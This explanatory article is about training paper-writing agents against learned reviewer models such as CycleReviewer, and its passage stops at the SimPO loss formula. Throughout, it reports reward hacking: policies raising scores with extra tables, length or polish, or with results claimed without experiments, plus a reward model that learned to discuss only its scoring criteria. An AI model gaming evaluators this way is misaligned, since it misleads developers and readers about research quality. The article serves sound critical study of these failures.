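# Training paper-writing agents with reinforcement learning against learned reviewer models

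## Reward models, peer review and automated paper writing

Some developers use a simulated peer reviewer to train research agents, which are systems built on large language models that draft papers or propose studies. They first train one language model on thousands of human peer reviews to predict the scores reviewers would give a paper. They then train a second model to write papers that score well with the first. In the main published case, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a writing model called CycleResearcher on the scores of a companion model called CycleReviewer.

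It is not yet known whether training a paper-writing agent against a learned reviewer model improves the research or only the review score. Reviews, whether by people or models, are based mostly on the manuscript and rarely involve rerunning the experiments. The agent can therefore raise its score by doing better research or by writing text that resembles better research, and training rewards both equally.

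### Training on a learned reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, such as a list of references with their abstracts, the policy assigns a probability to every possible output and writes a paper by sampling one output from that distribution. A reward model gives the output a numerical score, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make outputs similar to the high-scoring ones more probable. Training repeats these steps. A reviewer model is a reward model or evaluator that developers have fitted to human peer reviews.

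The reviewer model's score is a proxy for the gold reward, the actual quality of the research, which experimenters can only approximate with a stronger model or human judges. Suppose careful authors tend to include many ablation tables (results of experiments that remove one component of a method at a time), and human reviewers give their papers high scores. A reviewer model trained on those scores may learn to reward the tables instead of the careful work. The policy then gains reward by adding tables, even if the results in them are uninformative. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining reward through a flaw in how it is measured rather than by doing the task better. Overoptimization is the broader pattern in which training raises the proxy reward so far that the gold reward levels off or falls.

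The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The system writes n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If four drafts each deserve a 5 on a ten-point scale, a reviewer model's errors might make the scores 4.5, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.6. Best-of-4 then keeps the last draft and reports 5.6, but the extra 0.6 points are entirely reviewer error. When the drafts do differ in quality, selection favours both better drafts and drafts the reviewer model overrates, and the balance depends on how good the reviewer model is.

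A developer can also use the same four drafts to update the policy's weights. The developer marks the draft that scored 5.6 as better and the one that scored 4.5 as worse, then trains the policy to make the first more probable relative to the second. Two outputs marked this way form a preference pair. The pair records which draft scored higher but not by how much, so 5.6 against 4.5 gives the same training signal as 5.1 against 5.0. People can also mark the outputs, and developers often train reward models on such human preference pairs.

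Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works with the scores themselves. The policy writes a group of G outputs for one prompt, the reward model gives them scores r₁ to r_G, and each output receives an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Scores of 4, 5, 5 and 6 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which gives advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the last output more probable and the first less so. A more lenient reviewer that gave 7, 8, 8 and 9 would produce the same advantages, since only the standing within the group counts. Scores of 5.0, 5.1, 5.1 and 5.2 would too, which matters when the reviewer is noisy, because dividing by the standard deviation gives differences well inside the reviewer's margin of error as much weight as real ones. *OR Else* (2026)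 sets a minimum for the denominator, but this only guards against groups with almost no spread. Developers often run GRPO with many samples per prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, because an output's value depends entirely on the other outputs in its group.

How far training has moved a policy is itself measurable. KL divergence compares the trained policy π with a starting model π_ref:

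$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model is measured in nats. If the starting model claims a state-of-the-art result in half of its abstracts and the trained policy does so in 90 percent, that one choice contributes 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. A paper contains thousands of such choices, and their contributions add up. Many training objectives include a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the score, whether the changes in the policy are useful or harmful. If the penalty is 0.1 points per nat, a policy 10 nats from the starting model loses a full point, so the objective improves only if the average score rises by more than one point.

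### What peer-review data contain

Most reviewer models learn from OpenReview, the website that hosts submissions and reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and other machine-learning venues. ICLR is unusually useful because it publishes reviews even for papers it rejects, and a model trained only on accepted papers would have no examples of bad scores to learn from.

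Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, collected over 19,000 papers and 74,000 reviews from the 2024 and 2025 rounds. Each paper typically has three to five reviewers, and about two thirds have exactly four. A reviewer writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors, then gives sub-scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, a confidence rating, and an overall score. The overall scale nominally runs from 1 to 10, but in those two years reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. For 2026, the conference changed the options to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A score such as 5.4 is therefore an average. Area chairs (senior reviewers) also make a decision on every paper, and they consider more than the average score. The 2025 papers whose ratings rose during discussion had a mean final rating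 of 5.97, and a little over half of them were accepted.

These labels are noisy. Authors answer their reviewers in a rebuttal, and reviewers may then change their scores; in 2025 the average rose from 4.78 to 5.15. OpenReview displays only the final scores, so a developer who pairs them with the manuscript as first submitted trains the model to predict scores that may depend on a discussion missing from its input. Reviewers also disagree. When Kargaran and colleagues sorted each paper's four scores, the most common lowest score was 3 and the most common highest was 6, which is roughly the difference between a clear rejection and a marginal acceptance. Language models may also have written some of the reviews. ICLR (2026) ran two detectors over its reviews and alerted area chairs to those that both flagged as entirely machine-written. A reviewer model trained on recent rounds may therefore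 be learning partly from the output of other language models.

### Why developers use a reviewer as the reward

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, contrast open-ended research with formal theorem proving, where a proof assistant mechanically accepts or rejects each proof, and with program search, where a candidate program either performs or does not. A machine-learning paper has no such check. Its experiments may run and its numbers may be real while its question is trivial or its baseline weak. Of the nine systems in their survey that close the whole research loop, Ding and colleagues found none from the language-model era with an externally validated check inside the loop. A reviewer model offers a substitute, a score that at least covers the entire paper.

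Human reviewers could supply that number, but they are already short of time. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. Reinforcement learning would need thousands more reviews, for papers that nobody intends to publish. The same overload motivates much of the work on automated review. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), for example, cites severe reviewer fatigue as one reason for training a reviewer agent.

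Experiments are slow as well. The AI Scientist, a pipeline that Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, takes from several hours to about 15 hours to produce one paper when it works without a human-written code template. At ten hours each, 4,000 training papers would take 40,000 hours of running time. A reviewer model saves time because it needs only the text, but a reward that doesn't depend on running the experiments cannot distinguish real results from plausible ones.

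### Revising with reviews and training on them

Many paper-writing systems include an automated reviewer but do not train on it. The AI Scientist prompts existing language models to generate ideas, search the literature, write and run code, and draft the manuscript. Its Automated Reviewer is also a prompted model, OpenAI's o4-mini, using the NeurIPS conference guidelines. It reviews each paper five times with identical prompts, then acts as area chair and merges the five reviews into one verdict. Of the variants tested, only the five-review version improved every accuracy measure.

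Yamada and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's verdicts with ICLR's real decisions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its hit rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 69 percent on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66 percent on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Human reviewers also scored 66 percent in a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees. But the Automated Reviewer made different errors from the humans. It accepted 45 to 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 percent for the second human committee. Much of this leniency depends on the prompt's wording. In a smaller test, adding one instruction to reject when uncertain cut false acceptances from 45 to 18 percent but raised false rejections from 15 to 41 percent. A lenient reviewer is a problematic source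 of reward because it already accepts weak papers.

The AI Scientist puts little optimization pressure on that weakness. Yamada and colleagues use the reviewer to grade finished papers and compare configurations of the system. People, rather than the reviewer, chose which manuscripts to submit to a conference workshop.

ScientistTwo, a multi-agent system from Google, leans on its reviewer much harder. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, have a reviewer agent called ScholarPeer score each draft. If the score is below 8, other agents plan and run extra experiments, rewrite the paper and send it back, until it reaches 8 or the budget of rounds runs out. A second system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, scores the papers but has no part in the revisions. Such a judge, which scores the outputs without having supplied any of the feedback or reward behind them, is a held-out judge.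 On 49 problems from one conference, the average scores moved as follows:

| Review rounds | ScholarPeer (in the loop) | Stanford Agentic Reviewer (held out) | Held-out acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 69.4% |

The first round raised both judges' scores and added new experiments, so there is reason to think the papers got better. The second round raised the score from the in-loop reviewer, which had requested the changes, by another 0.7 points, while the held-out score stayed flat (it fell by 0.1, too little to count as a decline when individual papers vary by 0.6). The held-out judge is also a language model, so it may miss some of the same flaws as ScholarPeer.

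None of this changed a model's weights, so ScientistTwo starts its next paper with the same underlying models, even if a trick raised ScholarPeer's score on an earlier draft. By contrast, training on the scores makes whatever raised them, good or bad, more likely in every later paper, and further rounds of training build on it. Training also requires access to the weights, which is why Weng and colleagues built on open models and argue that agents running on commercial ones cannot be optimised in this way.

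*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists CycleResearcher alongside Remor, but the two systems train different models. Remor uses GRPO to train a model to write better reviews. CycleResearcher instead trains the paper-writing model, using a reviewer model to supply the reward, so the reviewer's mistakes can raise the paper-writing model's reward.

### Paper-writing agents in 2026

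Agents can now take a project from idea to finished manuscript, but the value of these manuscripts is disputed. People picked three of 37 AI Scientist write-ups for submission to an ICLR 2025 workshop, which accepted 70 percent of submissions. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

By September 2026, Nam and colleagues had reported that ScientistTwo outperformed the published human method on 86 of 107 problems. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave the resulting papers an average score of 5.7, compared with 5.5 for a sample of accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers and 6.1 for ICML 2026 spotlight papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns that this reviewer cannot be trusted on its own.

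Human experts have been much harsher on a different task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The papers' original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Automated reviews had flagged many of the same faults during the work, but the agents mostly added caveats to the text instead of redesigning the study.

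The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two models behind ScientistTwo, so the base model alone does not explain the gap. ScientistTwo starts from a published method with working code and a benchmark to beat, whereas these agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question. There were also only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan a larger set with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

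## How reviewer models are trained and how well they judge papers

CycleReviewer, which supplies CycleResearcher's reward, gives scores that are closer to the average human score than a single human reviewer's are. This is weaker evidence of good judgment than it sounds, and CycleReviewer and similar models have done much worse in later tests.

### How CycleReviewer produces a score

The dataset, Review-5k, contains 4,970 submissions to ICLR 2024 and more than 16,000 review comments. Weng and colleagues collected the papers and reviews from OpenReview. They used each paper's LaTeX source from arXiv if they could find it, and otherwise converted the PDF to text. Each entry pairs a paper with its written reviews, sub-scores, overall ratings and final decision. They trained on 4,189 papers and kept 781 for testing.

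The reviewer model is Mistral-Large-2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, fine-tuned for 12 epochs (complete passes through the data). It learns to produce the reviews that each paper actually received. The ratings are only a few characters in a long text, so this training gives them no extra weight.

To score a new paper, CycleReviewer reads the whole manuscript and writes the harshest review first. That review follows the ICLR form and ends with an overall score from 1 to 10. The model then writes progressively more favourable reviews. Finally, it takes the role of a senior reviewer, summarises the simulated panel's opinions and recommends acceptance or rejection. The reward is the average of the overall scores, so scores of 3, 5, 6 and 6 give a reward of 5.0.

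Weng and colleagues chose the ascending order to make the reviews differ from one another, but the reviews are still not independent. When four people review a paper separately, averaging their scores cancels part of each person's error. CycleReviewer is a single model that writes all four reviews as one continuous text, so each review depends on those before it. If the model misreads the method, all four reviews may contain the same mistake, and averaging won't remove it.

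### What a low scoring error shows

Nobody knows a paper's true score, so Weng and colleagues measure error against the other reviewers. They leave out one reviewer's score and average the remaining n − 1:

$$r'_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Proxy MSE (mean squared error) is the average of (rᵢ − r′ᵢ)² over the test papers, and Proxy MAE (mean absolute error) is the average of |rᵢ − r′ᵢ|. The printed formula has a maximum in place of the average, but the accompanying text describes an average. When a model is evaluated, its score replaces rᵢ. If a paper's human scores are 3, 5, 6 and 6 and the first reviewer is left out, the other three average 5.67. The first reviewer's squared error is then 7.1, while a model that gave the paper 5.2 would have a squared error of 0.2.

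On the test papers, individual human reviewers had a Proxy MSE of 2.34 and a Proxy MAE of 1.16, while CycleReviewer had 1.43 and 0.92. The general-purpose models that Weng and colleagues prompted to review the same papers all did worse than the humans, with Proxy MSEs from 3.02 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 6.61 (GPT-4o).

Weng and colleagues report that CycleReviewer has 48.77 percent lower Proxy MSE and 26.89 percent lower Proxy MAE than individual reviewers, but their own results give reductions of 39 and 21 percent. The reported percentages would require human errors of about 2.79 and 1.26. Weng and colleagues also give errors of 1.25 and 0.87 for the average of all n reviewers, but those numbers don't produce the reported percentages either.

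Even the smaller reductions do not show that CycleReviewer can tell good papers from bad ones. Suppose each paper has an underlying score, the average it would get from a very large number of reviewers, and that these underlying scores have variance A across papers. Each reviewer's score then scatters around the underlying score with variance W. If reviewers are independent, the expected squared errors are:

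$$\text{one human reviewer: } W + \frac{W}{n-1} \qquad\qquad \text{a constant guess: } A + \frac{W}{n-1}$$

The constant guess gives every paper the average score of all papers. Both errors include W/(n − 1), the noise in the average of the other reviewers' scores. The constant guess therefore has a lower error than the human reviewer whenever A is smaller than W, meaning that reviewers disagree about the same paper more than papers differ from each other.

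Weng and colleagues give no values for A or W, but with four reviewers per paper, the human error of 2.34 in their results implies that W is roughly 1.76. A program that always answered 5.5 would then outperform individual reviewers unless the underlying scores had a standard deviation above 1.3 points. The scores probably do not vary that much, since Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *ReviewRL* that a large share of the average ratings in their conference data fell between 5 and 6.

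By the same estimate, noise in the comparison score accounts for about 0.59 (1.76/3) of CycleReviewer's Proxy MSE of 1.43. That leaves about 0.84, so CycleReviewer beats the constant guess only if A is above 0.84. Its score is also an average, whereas each human reviewer had to pick one option from a coarse scale. The mean score of four new human reviewers would have an expected error of about 1.02, well below CycleReviewer's 1.43. In squared error alone, CycleReviewer is about as accurate as the mean score of two human reviewers.

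### Accept or reject

Decisions are a better test, because giving every paper the same verdict does no better than chance when half the papers were accepted. CycleReviewer's recommendation matched ICLR's decision for 74.24 percent of the test papers, compared with 75.40 percent for individual human reviewers. The test set seems to be split about evenly, judging by GPT-4o-mini's accuracy of 53 percent and macro F1 (a measure that weights accepted and rejected papers equally) of 35. A model gets roughly those numbers if it gives nearly every paper in a balanced set the same verdict. CycleReviewer therefore did well above chance and nearly as well as the human reviewers, who had an advantage because each reviewer's own score had counted towards the decision.

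It is less clear what CycleReviewer was detecting. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) looked for ways a model could predict acceptance without judging the paper. The problem is particularly bad for ICLR 2024, because the public files are the final versions of accepted papers but the anonymous drafts of rejected ones. In the raw files, author names were visible in 99.7 percent of accepted papers and 0.4 percent of rejected ones, and acknowledgements appeared in 74 percent and 2 percent respectively.

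Konan and colleagues also checked the data behind DeepReviewer, a later reviewer model by some of CycleReviewer's researchers. Traces of source markup remained in 79 percent of the accepted 2024 papers in that data and 41 percent of the rejected ones, so a model could predict acceptance better than chance from the file format. They did not audit Review-5k, CycleReviewer's dataset, but it covers the same conference year and also mixes LaTeX source with converted PDFs. Some of CycleReviewer's 74 percent accuracy may come from the same shortcut.

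PaperScorer is an attempt to measure how much of a review decision can be predicted from the paper alone. The researchers left out ICLR 2024 because models could still recognise accepted papers from the page layout after the researchers had removed the names. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on 24,888 ICLR submissions from other years, half of them accepted, to output a single word, "Accept" or "Reject". One version takes the extracted text as input and another takes images of the pages.

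On papers from 2025 and 2026, the text version was right 66.0 percent of the time and the image version 68.3 percent. DeepReviewer's larger version, with 14 billion parameters, reached 64.9 percent, and the best prompted model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 65.6 percent. Perfect accuracy is impossible because the decisions are partly random. Konan and colleagues used the NeurIPS experiment with two committees to estimate a ceiling of roughly 80 percent, though they call this estimate loose.

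A second PaperScorer model reached 77.5 percent accuracy on a larger collection of arXiv papers, but its labels are less reliable. Preprints have no record of rejection, so Konan and colleagues counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings. The accepted papers may also be versions uploaded after review, with improvements that the reviewers had asked for. The model's accuracy fell to 60.7 percent on ICLR papers.

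Very simple features account for much of what can be predicted about a decision. A logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features such as word count, number of references and mentions of figures, predicted ICLR decisions with 61.1 percent accuracy. That is 11 percentage points better than a coin toss, compared with 18 for PaperScorer. Paper length had by far the largest weight. Konan and colleagues also shrank all the pages of each paper into one image. The share of the text that the base model could read dropped from about 80 to 30 percent, but accuracy fell by only 2.2 points. They suspect that a paper's general look carries much of the information, although the remaining readable text may also have helped.

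Long, well-illustrated papers may be better on average, since authors who have done more work have more to report. But a policy can make a paper longer as easily as it can add the ablation tables in the earlier example.

PaperScorer was accurate for papers that human reviewers had rated very low or very high, while the prompted models reliably recognised only the lowest-rated ones. Every model that Konan and colleagues tested was close to chance on papers with middling ratings. PaperScorer's confidence helps indicate when to trust it. It was at least 70 percent confident about roughly a third of the ICLR papers, and was right on nearly 80 percent of those.

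### Judging ideas before the experiments

Some agents propose studies without carrying them out, so their reward has to come from the proposal alone. In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built IdeaRewardBench, a benchmark for this situation, and tested 23 existing evaluators on it. Each idea in the benchmark is a short card with a title, a research question, motivations, methods and an experiment plan. For most of the benchmark, a language model extracted these cards from real papers and removed identifying details.

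The evaluator usually sees two cards and must pick the better one. In the part based on peer review, one idea comes from an accepted paper and the other from a rejected paper in the same field and at the same conference, with average review scores at least half a point apart. In the part based on impact, one paper has gained citations at least twice as fast as the other. A smaller part has 50 pairs, each with one idea from a person and one from a language model, and two human experts chose the better idea in each pair. Random guessing would score 50 percent on every part.

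| Evaluator | Peer-review pairs | Citation pairs | Human against LLM ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight general reward models | 48–52% | 44–51% | 8–41% |
| CycleReviewer | 51.7% | 50.1% | 52% |
| DeepReviewer | 58.1% | 57.4% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 62.8% | 57.6% | 81% |
| IdeaReward (Qwen version) | 67.8% | 72.4% | 98% |

CycleReviewer's 51.7 percent is indistinguishable from guessing, since the sampling error on the 1,580 peer-review pairs is a little over one percentage point. But the test puts it at a disadvantage, because it learned from complete manuscripts and the cards contain no results, figures or discussion. The labels are also imperfect, because reviewers were judging whole papers. Xin and colleagues had people judge the ideas in 200 cases, and the judges' first choice agreed with the paper-based ranking 84.5 percent of the time.

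The result therefore shows that CycleReviewer's judgment does not carry over to unexecuted proposals, but it does not show how well CycleReviewer judges papers. Format cannot fully explain the result, because DeepReviewer is also a paper reviewer and did somewhat better. Qwen3.8-27B did better still without any training on reviews. A model trained on citation comparisons was the best existing evaluator on the citation pairs, at 60.6 percent, but it scored only 51.6 percent on the peer-review pairs.

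Xin and colleagues then trained their own reward model, IdeaReward, on 19,670 preference pairs. Its training targets the comparison itself. The model gives each idea a single number r, and the difference between two numbers determines the predicted probability that the first idea is better:

$$P(I_1 \text{ better than } I_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(I_1)-r(I_2))}}$$

IdeaReward is trained on pairs of ideas to raise the probability it gives to the preferred one. If one idea scores a point higher than the other, the model gives it a 73 percent probability of being preferred. The pairs come from past conference decisions and citation counts, and from artificial comparisons, such as an idea against a copy made worse in one respect. IdeaReward has only 8 billion parameters but beat all 23 existing evaluators, which suggests that the training data mattered more than the size of the model.

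The general reward models agreed with the experts on as few as 8 percent of the pairs that compared a human idea with a machine-written one, where random guessing would give about 50 percent. Xin and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards text written by language models. Developers train these reward models to recognise good chatbot answers, and a policy trained on one of them could gain reward by sounding more like a chatbot. CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer did not show this bias, but their 52 percent agreement with the experts was close to chance.

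IdeaReward's 98 percent also calls for some caution, because its training data included pairs of human-written and machine-written ideas. It may partly have learned to recognise machine writing, which would not help it choose between a policy's own drafts. But it must have learned more than that, because it agreed with the experts on 94 percent of pairs in which language models had written both ideas, compared with 60 percent for CycleReviewer.

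Reviewer models can also misjudge novelty. Xin and colleagues took 50 ideas from papers that had appeared on arXiv in 2025 and gave them to four evaluators, three of which could search the literature. The evaluators should have marked every idea as already published, but they judged between 42 and 100 percent of the ideas to be novel. One system, Intern-Atlas, retrieved the original paper for 80 percent of the ideas and still gave every idea a high novelty score. An agent trained on such scores would be rewarded for proposing work that had already been published.

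### Reviewers trained with reinforcement learning

CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer learned by imitating example reviews. Zeng and colleagues instead trained ReviewRL with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for the score it reached. They started from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. ReviewRL generates three questions about a paper and searches arXiv for related work. It then reasons about the paper, writes a review and gives a rating.

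Half of ReviewRL's reward comes from fixed rules. The main rule compares the predicted rating ŝ with the average human rating s:

$$R_{rc} = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

An exact match earns 1. If σ is one point, a rating one point off earns 0.61 and a rating two points off earns 0.14. The rules also subtract reward for missing parts of the required format. The other half of the reward comes from a second language model, which compares the review with a reference review and gives 1 if it prefers the new review and 0 if it doesn't. Zeng and colleagues added this judge because training on the rules alone produced generic reviews with accurate ratings.

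Training also went wrong when Zeng and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning on example reviews. The model began to rate almost every paper near 6, which is the constant guess from the earlier calculation. The model was rewarded for low error, and most human averages are close to 6, so this guess gets a fair amount of reward regardless of what the paper says. They prevented this by fine-tuning first and by including more papers with extreme ratings.

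They tested the finished model on 472 papers from ICLR 2025, chosen so that low, middling and high ratings were about equally common:

| Model | Mean squared error | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer (8 billion parameters) | 4.41 | 0.48 |
| DeepReviewer (7 billion parameters) | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| ReviewRL before reinforcement learning | 2.83 | 0.34 |
| ReviewRL | 2.59 | 0.63 |

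These errors are not comparable with CycleReviewer's earlier 1.43 because this test used a smaller version of the model and papers that vary much more in quality. Before reinforcement learning, ReviewRL had a much lower error than CycleReviewer or DeepReviewer, but it was the worst of the four models in the table at putting papers in the right order. A developer choosing a reward model by squared error would therefore have preferred it to both. Order matters more for training a policy, since methods such as preference pairs and GRPO compare drafts with each other.

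Reinforcement learning then improved both measures, raising the rank correlation from 0.34 to 0.63. But reinforcement learning does not always help. Konan and colleagues also tried GRPO on the accept-or-reject task, with 80 percent of the reward for the right decision and 20 percent for the right format. The resulting models were only 55 to 56 percent accurate on ICLR papers and accepted most of them. Konan and colleagues suggest that a single noisy decision per paper is too little feedback for learning a long chain of reasoning. ReviewRL's rating reward is more informative because it gives partial credit for near misses. Its training also began from a model that could already write reviews.

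Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, trained a more general evaluator called SciRM. It scores pieces of scientific writing, such as a related-work section or a peer review, rather than whole papers. It is given explicit criteria and an example for each possible score, and it explains its reasoning before giving a score. One model is meant to apply whatever criteria the user supplies, whereas CycleReviewer learned the reviewing habits of one conference.

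SciRM's first training stage uses GRPO. A correct score earns 1.5, an incorrect score within the scale earns 0.5, and an answer without a properly marked score loses 0.5. Early on, the model tried to exploit this reward by writing responses that discussed only the scoring criteria, so Şahinuç and colleagues added a penalty for answers that were too short or too long. A second stage, which produces SciRM-Ref, shows the model its earlier reasoning and prompts it to reconsider. Correcting a wrong score earns 1.0, keeping a right one earns 0.5, and changing a right score to a wrong one loses 1.0. The first answers are already fixed by then, so the model cannot earn the larger reward by making mistakes on purpose.

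SciRM-Ref averaged 76 percent accuracy over four tasks, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5.2 and 73 percent for SciRM, which had only the first stage of training. Its lead over SciRM comes from one task, in which the model decides whether two summaries agree about a paper's novelty. SciRM-Ref got 74 percent of these right and SciRM got 61 percent. But the summaries agreed in 56 of the 76 test pairs, so answering "they agree" every time would also score 74 percent. The stronger result is on judging how useful a review is to the authors, where SciRM scored 71 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 59 percent. Şahinuç and colleagues suggest using their models as rewards for training systems that write scientific text, but these tests do not measure how accurate the models would remain when a system is trained to raise the scores they give.

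### Papers written to score well

Training a policy against the evaluator can break the relationships that made it accurate on the test papers, whose writers had not trained against it.

Suppose a reviewer model gives equal weight to research quality and to polish, meaning features such as length, figures and confident structure. Suppose also that quality and polish have a correlation of 0.6 in human papers, because careful researchers tend to be careful writers. The model's scores would then have a correlation of 0.89 with quality, and the model would look excellent on any test set of human papers. But that correlation depends partly on quality and polish occurring together in human papers. If a policy learns to add polish without changing the research, its scores go up while the quality stays the same.

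When a human-written paper reports a large improvement over strong baselines, somebody has usually run the experiments, so the report is good evidence. CycleResearcher, however, writes its results sections without running any experiments. Nothing in Review-5k would train a reviewer model to treat these two kinds of reported results differently.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy depends on the source of the text. PaperScorer was 17 percentage points less accurate on ICLR papers than on arXiv papers, although everyone who wrote them was presumably trying to do good research. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the general reward models scored near chance on ideas taken from human papers and well below chance when the options included machine-written ideas. Neither experiment involved a policy trained against the evaluator, so both probably understate the problem.

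CycleReviewer gave an average score of 5.69 to papers accepted by conferences and 5.24 to a broad sample of preprints, a gap of 0.45 points. By the rough estimate above, its typical error on a single paper is about 0.9 points. Drafts by one policy on one topic may well differ by less than accepted papers and preprints do, so CycleReviewer's errors could often determine which draft scores highest. If those errors were random, they would mostly slow training, because a different kind of draft would score highest each time. Errors that depend on features of the text are worse, because the same kind of draft keeps scoring highest and the policy learns to write it.

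## How CycleResearcher is trained on CycleReviewer's scores

Weng and colleagues trained CycleResearcher in two stages. They first fine-tuned open models on published papers, which taught the models to turn a list of references into a complete manuscript. They then used CycleReviewer's scores to make the models more likely to write manuscripts that it rates highly. Most of the final score comes from the first stage, but CycleReviewer's errors can affect the models only in the second.

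### Learning to write from accepted papers

The first stage uses Research-14k, a dataset built from papers that major conferences such as ICLR, NeurIPS and CVPR accepted between 2022 and 2024. Weng and colleagues found the papers' LaTeX source on arXiv and removed comments and acknowledgments. They also collected the abstracts of the works that each paper cites. In each training example, the input is the reference list with these abstracts and the output is the paper.

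The dataset has 12,696 training examples and 802 test examples, and the test papers all appeared later than the training papers. These counts are hard to reconcile with the 7,725 papers that Weng and colleagues report gathering. Their conference slides describe the dataset as about 14,000 accepted papers.

The output also contains an outline, which Mistral-Large-2, the model CycleReviewer is based on, extracted from each paper. Weng and colleagues placed each part of the outline before the matching section, so the policy learns to plan a section before writing it. The policy starts with the motivation and main idea, then writes the title, abstract, introduction and method. Next it outlines the experiments and their results, writes them up, and finishes with the analysis and conclusion.

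Weng and colleagues trained three versions of CycleResearcher from existing models: Mistral-Nemo with 12 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion and Mistral-Large-2 with 123 billion. Each was trained for 12,000 steps. If a step covered 16 examples, as the reported batch size of 2 × 8 suggests, each model went through the training set about 15 times. According to the slides, this stage took about a month on 32 H100 processors.

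Papers are long for this kind of training, with outputs in Research-14k averaging 28,000 tokens (words or parts of words). During training, the 12B model could process 32,000 tokens at once, but the two larger models could process only 24,000, so an average paper exceeded their limit even without its references. Weng and colleagues randomly truncated examples that exceeded a model's limit.

Research-14k contains no rejected papers, so at this stage the policy learns only what accepted papers look like. Accepted papers usually report that the new method worked. A model that imitates them will tend to report that its own methods worked, whether or not they would.

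### From review scores to preference pairs

For the second stage, Weng and colleagues collected 4,152 recent machine-learning papers from arXiv and used only their reference lists as prompts. This makes the policy's task considerably easier, because a human author has already chosen a topic and found the relevant literature.

The policy writes three papers for each list, and CycleReviewer scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring papers form a preference pair.

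Weng and colleagues present this loop as a simulation of research, review and revision, but training revises only the policy's weights. CycleReviewer lists strengths and weaknesses for every paper, and training uses none of that text. The policy never receives a review or corrects a draft, unlike ScientistTwo's agents, which rewrite the same paper after each review. If CycleReviewer marks down a draft for a missing baseline, the policy learns only that the whole draft scored lower than another.

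The three papers are also likely to be fairly similar, because Weng and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 0.4. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature T, the system raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two next tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.4 changes them to about 0.73 and 0.27. The model then picks the likelier token more often, which keeps the text coherent but leaves fewer differences for the reviewer to judge.

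The reviewer's errors matter more when drafts are closer in quality. CycleReviewer's typical error is 0.9 points, by the rough estimate in the previous section. If its errors on three equally good drafts were independent and normally distributed with that spread, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 1.5 points on average. If the drafts instead varied in quality with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the draft marked as better would be the better one in about 65 percent of pairs. The real figure could be higher, because the reviewer may make the same error on all three drafts when they share a topic, and shared errors cancel in a comparison.

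Weng and colleagues repeat the process in rounds, each using a third of the dataset, or about 1,400 reference lists, to limit overfitting. The policy trains once on the resulting pairs, and the updated policy writes the papers for the next round. The comparisons stay relevant because the pairs always contain the kind of paper the current policy writes. Each round also builds on whatever was rewarded in the previous one.

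### The training objective

The second stage uses Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024). Weng and colleagues add a second term, and training adjusts the policy to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

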